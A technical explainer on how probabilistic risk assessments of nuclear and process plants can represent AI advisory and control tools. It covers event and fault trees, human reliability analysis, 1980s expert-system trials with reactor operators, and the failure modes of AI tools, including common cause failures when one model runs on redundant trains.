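# Representing AI Decision Support and Automation in Nuclear and Process Plant Risk Models

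## How plant risk models work and where AI tools enter them

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates how often an industrial plant will have a serious accident and which sequences of events would lead to it. Analysts list the disturbances that could start an accident, work out how equipment and people might respond to each, and assign a frequency or probability to every step. The method was developed mainly in the nuclear power industry, and chemical and offshore companies use similar methods. Many analysts outside the United States call it probabilistic safety assessment (PSA).

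Machine learning tools have begun to appear in nuclear and process plants, where they monitor equipment for wear, suggest to operators what accident they are facing, or adjust the plant directly. Such a tool could make an accident less likely, but its own failures could make one more likely. To make the risk model match the plant, an analyst has to decide where the tool belongs in the model and then quantify its effect on risk.

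In *PRA Basics for Regulatory Applications*, a training course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Calley and Knudsen (2016) reduce PRA to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what would follow. The first stage of answering them for a reactor is to estimate the core damage frequency (CDF), the expected number of core-damaging accidents per reactor-year, which regulators compare with set limits. Even if each reactor has a CDF of only one in ten thousand per year, a hundred reactors running for 40 years have a one-in-three chance of at least one core-damaging accident among them.

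### A broken tube, from the leak to the damaged core

In a pressurized-water reactor, hot water from the core runs under high pressure through thousands of thin metal tubes in a steam generator and boils a separate supply of water on the other side. If a tube breaks, radioactive coolant leaks into the steam side. Relief valves there open to the outside air, so the leak can bypass the containment building. The crew must work out which generator is leaking and shut it off, then cool the reactor and lower its pressure until coolant stops flowing through the break. Meanwhile, pumps replace the lost water from a tank that eventually runs dry.

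This happened at Palo Verde 2 in Arizona on March 14, 1993. According to *LER Number 529/93-001*, an analysis of the event, a defective radiation monitor, high alarm setpoints on two others and poor use of procedures helped delay the diagnosis by an hour. The crew isolated the leaking generator three hours after the break.

In the risk model, the break is the initiating event, and the model needs a frequency for it. *Initiating Event Rates at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Johnson and Ma, 2023) counts three tube ruptures in 1,962 reactor-critical years (years of actual running) from 1988 to 2020. The estimated frequency is 3.5 divided by 1,962, or about 1.8 × 10⁻³ per year, which is one rupture in roughly 560 years of running. The added 0.5 comes from a standard statistical starting assumption, which keeps the estimate above zero even for events not yet observed.

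An event tree shows what can happen after the rupture. It starts with the rupture on the left and runs right through a row of headings, called top events, roughly in the order the plant would need them. At each heading the line splits, up for success and down for failure. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence that ends in either a safe plant or core damage.

*Indian Point 2 Model* lists the hundred largest tube-rupture sequences for a former plant in New York State. The event tree behind the list has thirteen headings, four of them named for operator actions. In the largest sequence, the crew correctly isolates the leaking steam generator but fails to cool and depressurize the reactor before the generator overfills. It fails again to do so before the water tank runs dry, and core damage follows. The list splits this sequence into two equal entries, for two equally likely arrangements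 of the cooling-water pumps. Their combined frequency is 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ per year, half of the model's total for core damage from tube ruptures. The next largest sequence, in which the crew fails to isolate the generator and then fails to depressurize, adds about another sixth. These two sequences therefore account for about two-thirds of the plant's tube-rupture risk in the model, and every failure in them falls under an operator heading.

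The list also gives the probability of each sequence once a tube has broken. Comparing the two columns shows that the analysts assumed about 0.013 ruptures a year, about seven times Johnson and Ma's rate. Using the newer rate would reduce every frequency in the list to about a seventh of its value, without any change at the plant.

### Fault trees, and one sequence multiplied out

Each split in the event tree needs a probability. For equipment, analysts get it from a fault tree. They put the failure of a system at the top and work downward through OR gates, where any one input is enough, and AND gates, where all inputs must occur. They stop at basic events, such as a pump failing to start or a worker leaving a valve shut. Software then reduces the tree to its minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that cause the system to fail.

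Calley and Knudsen's teaching example is an emergency injection system with one tank, one manual valve, two pumps with a check valve each, and three motor-operated valves, any one of which can pass the flow. The system fails if it loses the tank (probability 10⁻⁶) or the manual valve (5 × 10⁻⁵). It can lose one pump (0.01) and still work, but losing both fails it, with a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴. Adding the probabilities of all the cut sets gives a system failure probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴.

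That sum assumes the two pumps fail independently, but a single maintenance error or design flaw can disable both. Analysts call this a common cause failure. If one failure in ten is of this kind, as the course exercise assumes, the pumps have a joint failure probability of 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻³ and the motor-operated valves have one of 3 × 10⁻⁴. The system's failure probability then rises almost tenfold, to 1.5 × 10⁻³.

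In one sequence, a tube breaks, high-pressure injection fails, and the crew does not cool the reactor fast enough for the low-pressure pumps to take over. A similar scenario ranks third at Indian Point 2. The numbers below are illustrative and use the teaching system in place of the real injection pumps.

| Step | Value | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|
| A tube ruptures | 1.8 × 10⁻³ per year | Operating record |
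| High-pressure injection fails | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | Fault tree |
| Crew fails to cool and depressurize in time | 1.1 × 10⁻² | Human reliability analysis |
| Core damage by this route | 3 × 10⁻⁸ per year | Product of the three |

The result is one such accident in about 33 million reactor-years. A full model adds up many such products to get the CDF. Each probability in the chain is conditional on everything that has already happened in the sequence.

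### The human part

The crew's 0.011 comes from human reliability analysis (HRA). Analysts read the emergency procedures and look for actions whose failure could change the course of an accident. Each failure becomes a human failure event (HFE), worded much like an equipment fault: "operators fail to depressurize before the tank empties." An HFE can be a basic event in a fault tree or a heading in the event tree. Analysts first use deliberately pessimistic probabilities to screen out the events that hardly affect the result, then analyze the rest in detail.

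Most HRA methods share the same arithmetic, as Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024) explain in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*. The analyst takes a standard value for the kind of task and modifies it for the context. In SPAR-H, a method that Idaho National Laboratory (INL) developed for the NRC, the standard values are 0.01 for diagnosing a problem and 0.001 for carrying out an action. Eight performance-shaping factors (PSFs) can raise or lower them: available time, stress, complexity, training, procedures, the quality of the interface, fitness for duty and work processes. In its simplest form, the human error probability (HEP) is

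HEP = 0.01 × (multipliers for diagnosis) + 0.001 × (multipliers for action).

If every multiplier is 1, the HEP is 0.011, as in the table. Barely adequate time for the diagnosis has a multiplier of 10, which raises the HEP to 0.101. Extra time has a multiplier of 0.1, which lowers it to 0.002. The frequency of the whole sequence changes in proportion, so the judgment of how much time is available can change it by a factor of about fifty, from about 5 × 10⁻⁹ to 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per year.

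Simulators give some basis for that judgment. *A Human Performance Analysis on Emergency Tasks of a Nuclear Power Plant*, by Jung, Park and Kim of the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI), analyzes records of 112 simulated accidents from 24 crews training on a full-scope simulator of a Korean plant. In the simulated tube ruptures, crews took a mean of about 20 minutes to identify and isolate the faulty steam generator, with a standard deviation of three minutes. The Palo Verde crew, who faced a real rupture with a broken monitor, took three hours.

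The context includes the crew's own earlier mistakes. In the Indian Point 2 model, the probability that late depressurization fails depends on whether the crew isolated the generator correctly. If it did not, the analysts add the chance of a misdiagnosis, because no earlier success shows that the crew understood the accident.

In HRA, analysts mostly model errors of omission, in which someone fails to take a required action. They seldom model errors of commission, in which someone takes a wrong action, because these are hard to foresee and the methods for quantifying them are weak. This gap matters for AI because wrong advice from a machine could lead to errors of commission. Analysts also disagree on how to model the errors they do include. Boring (2018), in *Overview of the 2017 Revision to IEEE Standard 1082*, cites an estimate of more than 60 HRA methods, and Calley and Knudsen call the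 human contribution a principal source of uncertainty in PRA.

In the PSA of a Korean reference plant, Jung and colleagues attribute 44% of the CDF to human error (28% to diagnosis and 16% to execution). Common cause failures account for 34% and random equipment failures for 16%.

The 44% is based on Fussell-Vesely importance, the share of total risk in cut sets that contain a given event. Most cut sets contain several events, so the shares overlap and add up to more than 100%. In one of Calley and Knudsen's examples, cut sets containing a single pump account for 95% of the risk. Scaling the shares of all four components to sum to 100% reduces the pump's share to 49%. Jung and colleagues also normalized their figures, so human error may well contribute to more than 44% of the Korean plant's risk. The figure is a good reason to take operator support seriously, but it does not carry over to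 other reactors because it comes from one plant, analyzed before 2007 with an HRA method from 1987.

### Four places for an AI tool

An AI tool can affect four parts of the model: initiating event frequency, component reliability, operator actions, and automatic control.

A program that recognizes the early signs of a failing feedwater pump could let the owner repair it before the reactor has to shut down, and the analyst would then lower the frequency of the initiating event "loss of feedwater." Johnson and Ma count five such events at US reactors in 2022, in 86 reactor-critical years, so a real improvement might show up in the record before long. Tube ruptures are much rarer. The whole US fleet of pressurized-water reactors can expect about one a decade at the current rate, so even if a tool halved that rate, it would take decades of operating data to show the improvement.

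Monitoring can also make standby equipment more reliable, but common cause failures can limit the benefit. Suppose a tool catches developing faults in the two injection pumps of the teaching example and halves each pump's probability of failing independently. In the fault tree, the probability of the cut set containing both pump failures falls to a quarter of its original value. The system's failure probability falls by only 5%, because most of it comes from common cause failures, which the tool doesn't reduce. A larger improvement would require the tool to catch faults that the pumps share.

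One example for operator actions is EGIS, a support system that Kang and Lee (2022) describe in *Concept of an intelligent operator support system for initial emergency responses*. They cite the 44% figure as part of their case for it. A neural network identifies the type of accident from plant data, and rule-based logic picks out the procedure steps that need attention. The operators still carry out the steps, so EGIS is an AI advisory system. In four simulated versions of a coolant leak, it reduced the number of operator tasks from 71 to three or fewer. An analyst might represent this as a more favorable PSF for time or for the interface, which would lower the HEP. But fewer tasks do not necessarily mean fewer errors, and Kang and Lee left it to a later study to evaluate how much EGIS improves performance. A tool of this kind also depends on accurate inputs, and one that relied on the radiation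 monitors at Palo Verde would have started from the same bad readings as the crew.

Automatic control removes the person between the output and the plant. A controller that adjusts feedwater flow would enter a fault tree as one more component, which can fail by doing nothing or by doing the wrong thing. Liu, Ma and Lane, of INL and the NRC, find the reliability of conventional digital controls hard to quantify because operating experience is limited, failure modes lack a consistent classification, and PRA models represent the links between hardware and software poorly. A learning controller has the same problems. Puisa, Artioli and Nelson (2025), of the engineering firm Mott MacDonald, expect more automation in nuclear plants with a human who can still take over, and do not expect fully autonomous control soon. If the human takes over too late, that is again a human failure event.

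### Who works on the question

Much of the work comes from a few institutions. INL built SPAR-H and since the 1980s has helped produce the failure rates and event frequencies in the NRC's own risk models, as Ma describes in *Operating Experience Data Analysis for U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the power industry, publishes the HRA Calculator, one of the most widely used tools for computing HEPs. In Korea, KAERI collects data on crews, and Kang and Lee work at the Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology. The Halden project in Norway, under the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, studies people and automation in simulators. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraning, 2024) describes a laboratory there in which operators working alone face scenarios built around automation failures.

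Regulators are still preparing for AI. NRC's web page *Super Intelligence* (2026), titled after the US government's adopted term for AI, lists a steering committee, a strategic plan and a public workshop in September 2026. Participants in a Nuclear Energy Agency project have worked through a mock case of AI in real-time plant monitoring, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026). Skogstad and colleagues think analysts could represent AI in risk models through existing PSFs such as interface quality or training, but note that nobody set the values of those PSFs with AI in mind.

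Engineers were working on AI for nuclear plants by the 1980s, when developers were offering expert systems to control-room operators. Kang and Lee published EGIS in 2022. Bye (2026), writing from Halden in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, says that three years earlier nobody mentioned AI and nuclear power in the same sentence, which may fairly describe regulators' attitudes but overlooks this earlier engineering work.

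## What happened when expert systems were offered to operators in the 1980s

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania, and coolant drained from the reactor. A control room light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve was shut. Misled by a water-level reading, they then believed that the reactor held too much water. With more than a hundred alarms going off, they cut back the emergency injection that had started automatically. About half of the core melted. Cutting back the injection was an error of commission, the kind that plant risk models mostly leave out.

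Much of what the operators needed to know was available in the control room, but it was scattered and hard to interpret. The NRC's *Task I.D*, one of the reforms that followed, was meant to give operators better information. It required every plant to install a safety parameter display, which brings the most important readings together. Many vendors went further and offered systems that would help operators decide what to do. *A Method for Analytical Evaluation of Computer-Based Decision Aids*, a report for the NRC by Rouse, Kisner and colleagues (1984), describes these systems and reviews twelve of them. Rouse and colleagues remark that a newcomer to the field might conclude that there were more types of decision aid than types of decision needing help, partly because some designers made sweeping claims.

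The industry also rewrote its emergency procedures to start from symptoms, such as a falling water level, so that a crew could restore cooling without first working out what had broken. The paper versions were awkward to use because operators had to repeat steps, move between procedures and read warnings that did not apply to the state of the plant. A computer that already received the plant's readings could, in principle, do some of this work for them.

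### How a rule-based system reached its advice

An expert system of the 1980s was a program that stored specialists' knowledge as rules of the form "if this condition holds, then draw this conclusion or take this action." A separate part of the program, the inference engine, applied the rules to the facts at hand. A very small system for tube ruptures might have three rules:

1. If reactor pressure is falling and radiation in the steam lines is high, then suspect a broken tube.
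2. If a broken tube is suspected and the water level is rising in one steam generator without extra feedwater, then that generator is leaking.
3. If a generator is leaking, then advise the crew to isolate it.

In forward chaining, the engine starts from the plant readings, applies every rule whose conditions hold, adds the conclusions to its list of facts, and repeats until nothing new follows. In backward chaining, it starts from a suspected conclusion, such as a leak in generator B, and searches for readings that would support it. Developers wrote every rule in such a system, whereas a neural network learns from data. An engineer could therefore trace any advice back to the rules and readings behind it. The advice could still be wrong if a rule was missing or mistaken, or if a sensor gave a false reading.

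One of the first such systems for reactor accidents was REACTOR, developed at EG&G Idaho, the contractor that ran the national laboratory now called INL. In *REACTOR*, Nelson (1982) compares an operating crew to a doctor. A healthy plant needs little attention, but in an emergency a wrong diagnosis or treatment can have severe consequences. REACTOR was to combine two strategies. The event-oriented strategy identifies the accident, such as a pipe break, and applies the remedy. The function-oriented strategy checks whether safety functions such as core cooling are still being performed and looks for a way to restore any that are lost. Nelson introduced the response tree for that purpose.

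### Response trees

A response tree maps all the ways a plant can perform one safety function, which its designers called success paths. It is close to the reverse of a fault tree, because it shows the combinations of working parts that keep a system running.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Use of Expert Systems in Nuclear Safety* (1990) reprinted a worked example on the low-pressure injection system of LOFT, a small test reactor in Idaho. The system could draw water from four sources, drive it with either of two pumps and deliver it to the reactor at three points. Two cross-connections let water pass from one side of the system to the other, and two heat exchangers could cool it. The full tree has 144 success paths.

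Some paths were better than others because the water sources differed in cleanliness and the injection points in how well they cooled the core. One of the cross-connections also took a long time to use, since someone had to leave the control room and position valves by hand in the containment basement. The designers asked LOFT's operators for their preferences, turned these into rules ranked by importance, and numbered the paths accordingly. If equipment failed, the aid would discard every path that depended on it and recommend the lowest-numbered path that remained. In the worked example, the main water tank, pump A and one injection point are unavailable. The remaining paths all use pump B, with one of three water sources and one of two injection points, and the rules select path 24B. The aid could then fill in a general procedure with the valves and pumps for that path.

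A computer does all of this bookkeeping faster and more reliably than a person under stress, so a crew with the aid could be expected to do better than one without it.

### Four trials with operators

The first test took place in 1983. The prototype ran on color displays with a transparent touch panel and was connected to a computer simulation of the reactor, according to *Experimental evaluation of an expert system for nuclear reactor operators*. The experiment compared the performance of 28 reactor operators with and without the aid. They had to line up the piping to inject coolant and stop a rise in temperature despite equipment failures. The aid did not improve their performance, EG&G Idaho reported in *Response tree evaluation*.

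An experiment of that size could have missed a real benefit. If the operators were split into two equal groups, a standard significance test would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if operators with the aid performed about 1.1 standard deviations better on average, which is a large effect. The result is therefore evidence against a large improvement but only weak evidence against a modest one.

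EG&G Idaho then built an enhanced version, the automated response tree system. Nelson and Blackman (1985), in a second *Response tree evaluation*, tested it in another controlled experiment with trained reactor operators and compared the results with those of the first. The project aimed to evaluate the aid and to give the NRC a technical basis for guidelines on designing and evaluating computerized aids in general. The committee behind the IAEA report, which met in 1988, recommended the response tree as an appropriate strategy for processing information in accident-management advisory systems. That recommendation concerns how to organize knowledge of the plant and is not evidence that crews perform better.

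EPRI developed its Emergency Operating Procedures Tracking System (EOPTS) for the new emergency procedures. The version for boiling-water reactors had 601 rules and took in 380 plant readings, updated every eight seconds, according to *Verification of EPRI's nuclear power plant Emergency Operating Procedure Tracking System (EOPTS)*. EOPTS suggested which procedures fitted the state of the plant and tracked the steps that operators took. To test it, Spurgin, Orvis and colleagues (1988), in *Testing an expert system*, put control room crews through simulated accidents with and without the system. Their paper is mainly about method, including how to connect the software to a plant simulator and what to measure. This trial was closer to real conditions than the first response-tree test, because whole crews used the aid alongside the procedures they would follow in an emergency.

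The fourth trial took place in the spring of 1991 at the Halden project, on a full-scope simulator of a pressurized-water reactor. It tested DISKET, a rule-based system that the Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute had developed to diagnose plant disturbances. *Effects on operators' problem solving behaviour* (Endestad, Holmstroem and Volden, 1992) reports that operators who used DISKET made better diagnoses. They also took a more direct route to an answer and searched much less widely than operators without it.

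### Why the results may have differed

In Rouse and colleagues' classification of aids, DISKET supported situation assessment, or working out what is happening. The response tree supported planning by helping operators choose how to respond to a loss of cooling. EOPTS did some of both and also tracked the execution of the steps. An experienced operator may need little help choosing a pump and a water source once they understand the problem, but considerable help recognizing an unfamiliar fault.

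The difference also matters in a risk model. With SPAR-H's standard values, an aid that halved diagnosis errors would lower the HEP from 0.011 to 0.006, while one that halved action errors would lower it only to 0.0105.

The trials also measured different things. At Halden, the reported gain was in the quality of diagnosis, which DISKET was built to provide. In Idaho, operators had to bring a temperature under control, so several more steps lay between any help from the aid and the measured result. A crew can have the right diagnosis and still act too late, so the Halden result alone does not show that DISKET would have improved the outcome of accidents.

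The difficulty of the problems probably also affected the results. In *A laboratory evaluation of a human operator support system*, Sassen, Buiël and Hoegee (1994) built a monitoring and diagnosis system for a simulated nuclear plant and compared operators who used it with a control group in a conventionally equipped control room. The aided operators did better when several failures had combined to cause the malfunction, and also when they had not practiced that malfunction in training. This suggests that an experiment using familiar problems could easily find no benefit. Sassen and colleagues also suggest that an aid might worsen performance by leaving operators mentally underloaded if they only have to follow advice, or overloaded if they have to understand and check one more system. Overload could explain the 1983 result, since participants had to work with a new display while the simulated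 reactor heated up, but the experiment did not establish the cause.

For a PRA, the narrower search at Halden is perhaps as important as the better diagnoses. If DISKET's rules cover the fault, a narrower search saves time. If they do not, the wide search that unaided operators carried out might find the fault when a narrower one would not. An aid could therefore improve diagnosis on average but worsen it in the few rare accidents that dominate the risk. The results of Sassen and colleagues weaken this concern somewhat, because their aid helped most with unpracticed and multiple faults. But the system's designers may have foreseen faults that were new to the operators. Testing the concern would require accidents that neither the operators nor the designers had foreseen.

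### How analysts judged the aids

To include such an aid in a PRA, an analyst needed to know how much it changed the probability of a human failure event. Most methods of the time did not estimate this. In the first stage of the NRC's 1984 method, by Rouse and colleagues, the evaluator classifies the aid by the decisions it supports. In the second, the evaluator works out what messages the aid should give in each situation, what form they should take, and what an operator must know to understand them. The evaluator then compares this ideal with the actual design to judge the aid's "understandability" and list the training and display changes it needs.

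Rouse and colleagues tried the method on a hypothetical aid for restoring safety functions at a pressurized-water reactor, and warned that the method relies heavily on the evaluator's skill. Understandability affects human error, since operators are likely to misuse advice they do not understand, but the method does not convert understandability into a probability. An analyst could use the result to justify a more favorable rating of the interface, but would still have to choose the size of the effect by judgment.

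The IAEA's 1990 report has a chapter on expert systems and PSA, but it covers how an advisory system could use the plant's risk model, not how the risk model should represent the system. A paper in the same volume by Grandi, Ferreri and Kunst, of Argentina's atomic energy commission, lists conditions for licensing an expert system. The system must recommend the same actions as the plant's procedures, and regulators must approve any knowledge it contains beyond those procedures. It must also work in real time, state how confident it is in each conclusion, and allow for measurement errors and failed instruments.

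Requiring an aid to match the procedures makes it easier to license but limits what it can contribute. The aid can help a crew find the right step sooner or avoid skipping one, but it cannot correct a wrong procedure. Moieni, Spurgin and Singh (1994), in *Advances in human reliability analysis methodology*, mention an error in one plant's feedwater restoration procedure that prevented at least 14 crews from restoring feedwater in the simulator. An aid that followed the same text would have given them the same wrong instruction. In a fault tree, this would be a common cause failure of the procedure and the aid, and an analyst who treated the two as independent checks would overstate the aid's benefit.

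Few of these systems were in regular use at the time. Boger, of the Israel Atomic Energy Commission, searched an international database for the IAEA report and found 276 publications on expert systems in nuclear plants, most from 1982 or later. About two-thirds came from research institutions rather than industry, and very few came from regulators. Boger concluded that the field was still in research and development.

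The most direct attempt to bring the aids into PRA came in 1992, when the NRC funded a project on computerized emergency procedures of the EOPTS kind by the Accident Prevention Group, a San Diego consultancy where Spurgin worked. In the first phase, the group reviewed several systems and drafted simple reliability models of a crew working with one. For the second, it proposed to develop these models and apply them to a couple of important accident sequences from a published PRA. This would have put the aid and the crew into the same calculation, much as analysts now propose to do with event trees that have separate branches for right and wrong advice. The group described the resulting effect on safety as "notional," so the project was a demonstration of how a plant might estimate the benefit, not a source of figures for any plant's licensing case.

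Simulator data could in principle have provided the inputs. Moieni and colleagues describe OPERAS, a program that recorded plant conditions, alarms and operator actions during training exercises. EPRI had it installed at Diablo Canyon in California and Millstone 1 in Connecticut, and intended it partly for estimating error probabilities. Moieni and colleagues list comparing crews with and without computerized procedures among its potential applications.

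Rare errors, however, take many runs to measure. If an aid halved an HEP of 0.011, researchers would need about 4,200 independent runs with the aid and as many without it to have an 80% chance of confirming the reduction by counting failures. Researchers today face the same problem when they test newer aids on crews.

Guidance from the NRC and the industry concentrated on verification and validation, which means checking that developers have built the software correctly and that it does what its users need. EPRI's *Verification of EPRI's nuclear power plant Emergency Operating Procedure Tracking System (EOPTS)* describes tools for testing the system's rules and the program that ran them, and reports problems in both and how they were resolved. The work was demanding because rules can interact, and 601 rules form about 180,000 pairs. In 1995 the NRC published general guidelines on verifying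 and validating expert systems as NUREG/CR-6316. Such checks reduce the chance of wrong advice, but they do not measure how often a system still gives it or how crews respond.

The IAEA's *Use of computers to enhance nuclear power plant diagnosis and operator response* (1998) lists questions a regulator is likely to ask about a proposed system. They include whether the system is the operator's only source of advice, what would happen if the operator acted on bad advice, and whether the designer makes any numerical claim about the system's integrity. The designer must justify any such claim, but the report gives no method for doing so. It mentions HRA only briefly, as a useful way to decide which tasks to give to people and which to machines. It also states that nobody had yet fully developed a reliable way to verify and validate expert systems.

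No plant PRA from this period is known to have taken numerical credit for an expert system advising its operators. Some credit may have gone unnoticed, because an analyst who considered a control room unusually good could have lowered an HEP through the ordinary factor for interface quality without naming the expert system that improved it.

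## Placing the AI tool in the risk model and listing its failures

Before looking for probabilities, an analyst has to decide what the AI tool can affect, how quickly its mistakes would reach the plant, and what equipment or people could still prevent harm. The same kind of neural network could plan next year's pump maintenance or move a feedwater valve, and each use needs different events in the PRA. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the UK's nuclear regulator, recommends analyzing the whole system around the AI before the AI component. One reason is that developers rarely specify how a learned model should behave in every situation, so an analyst who starts with the component has little to compare its behavior against.

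### Position in the control loop

Bye sorts nuclear applications by how they relate to the control loop, meaning the functions that directly influence the plant in real time, including the operators' work.

Ordinary process control, such as a controller that holds the water level in a tank, is at the center. A learned controller there can act within seconds, without anyone reviewing each output. Its failure could start an accident or disable equipment that the crew needs later. The safety shutdown system backs up process control. Bye does not consider the shutdown system ready for AI, since engineers traditionally protect it with diverse equipment, analog backups and formal proofs, and the industry has been wary of using even conventional digital equipment there.

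In the control room, a tool might filter alarms, diagnose a fault or suggest a procedure. Its mistakes reach the plant through the crew, usually over minutes, and both the crew and the shutdown system can stop them. Bye also allows for AI that bypasses the control room and acts on the plant while operators can still interrupt it.

Maintenance planning, design and reviews of past events are offline uses, where the users are engineers with more time to check a result. A tool can move into the loop without a software change, for example if a plant connects its search tool for old event reports to a display that advises operators during an accident.

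Bye then considers whether the tool is confined. A confined tool has limited inputs and outputs, so engineers can test it for its intended use and provide backups for its possible failures. A controller that reads one water level and moves one valve is a good candidate, but a language model that answers any question an operator types is not. Bye notes that developers may be pleased with 94% correct answers. The remaining 6% is an error rate about 60,000 times the failure rate of around one in a million that Bye gives for nuclear process control.

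However, having few inputs does not guarantee that a network has been thoroughly tested. Even a network with two inputs can receive a pair of readings unlike any in its training data. Bye does not settle what criteria should define confinement.

The analyst also needs to know which system the safety claim depends on. If a conventional system would keep the plant safe whatever the AI did, the claim depends on that system, and the AI can be useful without being highly reliable. One way to check is to assume in the PRA that the tool never helps. If the CDF barely changes, the plant does not depend on the tool's help. The analyst must separately consider whether the tool could do harm, for example by shutting a valve that should be open.

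### How an offline tool can leave a hidden fault

Maintenance errors can disable equipment long before an accident reveals the problem. HRA specialists call these type A failures, and Bye cites them as a link between offline work and online safety.

Instrument calibration is an example. Researchers at Halden began applying an early form of machine learning to it in the 1990s. Suppose a modern tool wrongly reports that a water-level transmitter has drifted, and a technician adjusts it to correct the supposed drift. The reading will then be wrong until the next calibration, perhaps 18 months later. If this happens in one calibration in a thousand, the transmitter has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong when an accident begins. The analyst would enter the miscalibration as a human failure event in the fault tree, beneath the loss of that transmitter.

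Plants often have four such transmitters and compare them to find a faulty one. If the tool misjudges all four in the same way, they will agree and the comparison will not reveal the error. Treating the errors as independent would give a probability of 10⁻¹² for all four being wrong, while the true value could be close to 10⁻³.

### Six failures and their places in the model

The table uses a tool that watches for steam generator tube ruptures and tells the crew which generator is leaking.

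| Failure | Example | Place in the model |
|---|---|---|
| No output | The tool stops during the accident | Basic event in a fault tree for loss of advice; the crew continues unaided |
| Late output | The tool names the generator after the crew has chosen a course of action | Event-tree branch, with a probability that depends on the time available |
| Wrong output | The tool names a sound generator, or reports a rupture when there is none | Event-tree branch for wrong advice; a possible initiating event if a false report leads the crew to upset the plant |
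| Wrong output stated with confidence | The tool names a sound generator and gives a certainty of 99% | Separate event-tree branch with its own HEP |
| Silent degradation | The tool becomes less accurate after the plant replaces its steam generators | Hidden fault beneath "wrong output," present until someone checks the tool's accuracy |
| Bad update | A new version confuses two generators | Human failure event before the accident, beneath "wrong output" and common to every copy |

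The first three rows largely match a classification from INL and three universities. In *Failure Mechanism Traceability and Application in Human System Interface of Nuclear Power*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2022) divide failures of information into missing information, information that appears when it should not, bad timing and wrong values. A wrong value can look normal, as when a faulty converter turns a high pressure signal into an ordinary reading. Chen and colleagues include a failure only if they can trace it to a controller or person who uses the information.

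Some tools display a message only when they detect a fault. If such a tool stops working, the crew sees the same blank screen as when the tool finds no fault. Unless a separate signal shows that the tool is running, the analyst should treat this failure as a wrong output rather than "no output", because the crew may take the blank screen to mean that the plant is healthy.

The tool's reported confidence has its own branch because it affects how the crew responds. Even when the software error is the same, operators have a reason to check the tool's answer if it reports 55% certainty, but not if it reports 99%.

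Silent degradation and bad updates are causes of the other failures. An analyst who listed them as alternatives to "wrong output" could count the same error twice. They also differ in how long they last, which depends on how often the plant checks the tool. Adelard distinguishes models trained once before use from models that keep learning during operation. The second kind in effect updates itself continually, and Adelard thinks showing that every possible change is safe would probably be infeasible in most cases. A PRA of such a tool could soon describe a version that the plant no longer runs.

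### INL's fault trees for digital systems

INL developed RESHA, a method for finding failures in digital control systems. It emphasizes software faults that defeat several redundant parts at once. *A Redundancy-Guided Approach for the Hazard Analysis of Digital Instrumentation and Control* (2020) explains that many concepts from analyzing analog equipment still apply, but common cause failures of software are a main concern.

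In the version Chen and colleagues describe, the analyst begins with an ordinary fault tree of hardware failures, then adds two branches for each digital unit. The software branch covers defects inside the unit, and the dependency branch covers bad information from the sensors and other units that supply it. The analyst repeats this for each supplying unit until every software event is an internal defect of some unit. If the same failure appears in several redundant divisions, the analyst treats it as a common cause failure.

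INL tried RESHA on an early design of a safety system by GE-Hitachi, a reactor vendor. *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Shorthill, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that RESHA identified two possible software common cause failures where the vendor's fault tree had one. The two trees gave failure probabilities of the same magnitude, but this is weak evidence for them because INL had used the vendor's component probabilities.

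Park, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Advanced Human-System Interface Risk Analysis Based on Redundancy-guided Systems-theoretic Hazard Analysis*, extended the approach to the displays that operators use. Existing HRA methods rate how good an interface is but essentially assume that its hardware and software work. Park and colleagues propose to estimate each HEP twice, once for a working interface and once for a failed one, and to use a fault tree for the chance of failure:

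HEP = P(interface works) × HEP(working) + P(interface fails) × HEP(failed).

One published example is the interface for manually shutting down an APR1400, a Korean reactor. The calculated failure probability for the whole interface is 9.2 × 10⁻⁴. Two ordinary display systems have failure probabilities of 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ and 5.3 × 10⁻⁴, and a safety-grade system that supplies information to both has one of 9.7 × 10⁻⁵. The ordinary systems' probabilities add up to 1.02 × 10⁻³, which counts the safety-grade system's probability twice. Subtracting it once gives 9.2 × 10⁻⁴, so the published total is the chance that at least one display system has failed. The chance that both ordinary systems have failed is only about 9.7 × 10⁻⁵, almost all of it from the system they share.

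If a crew with a failed interface always errs, the published total raises SPAR-H's HEP of 0.011 by 8%. If the crew needs only one of the two displays, the increase is less than 1%. Park and colleagues had not yet decided which HRA method suits a failed interface.

### What carries over to learned software

The hardware and dependency branches apply to an AI tool with little change, since it also runs on computers and takes readings from sensors. Analysts can draw on some operating experience for these branches. The NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*, published in June 2026, analyzes digital failures in two databases, one with records going back to 1997.

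The software branch needs more work. INL's methods for estimating software failure probabilities rely on how developers introduce, find and remove defects. Shorthill and colleagues point out that training data largely determine what a learned model does, and that developers can retrain the same network for a different task. The model can therefore produce wrong output even if its code has no defects. An analyst could allow for this by putting two events in the branch, one for a programming defect and one for a situation that the training data did not cover.

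Shorthill and colleagues count failures of a learned model per demand, meaning per input, rather than per hour. They tried a formula in which reliability falls as the model handles more inputs, but found it misleading because software does not wear out with use. The failure probability can still rise if the plant drifts from the conditions in the training data.

Chen and colleagues also assume that, in the worst conditions, wrong information always leads to a wrong action. This is reasonable for an automatic controller but too pessimistic for an advisory system, since an operator can reject the advice.

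### One model on several trains

Safety systems often have redundant trains, which are separate sets of equipment that can each do the job. Installing the same AI model on every train undermines this protection. Software fails when a condition triggers a defect. Identical copies have the same defects and are likely to receive similar readings in an accident, so they could all fail together.

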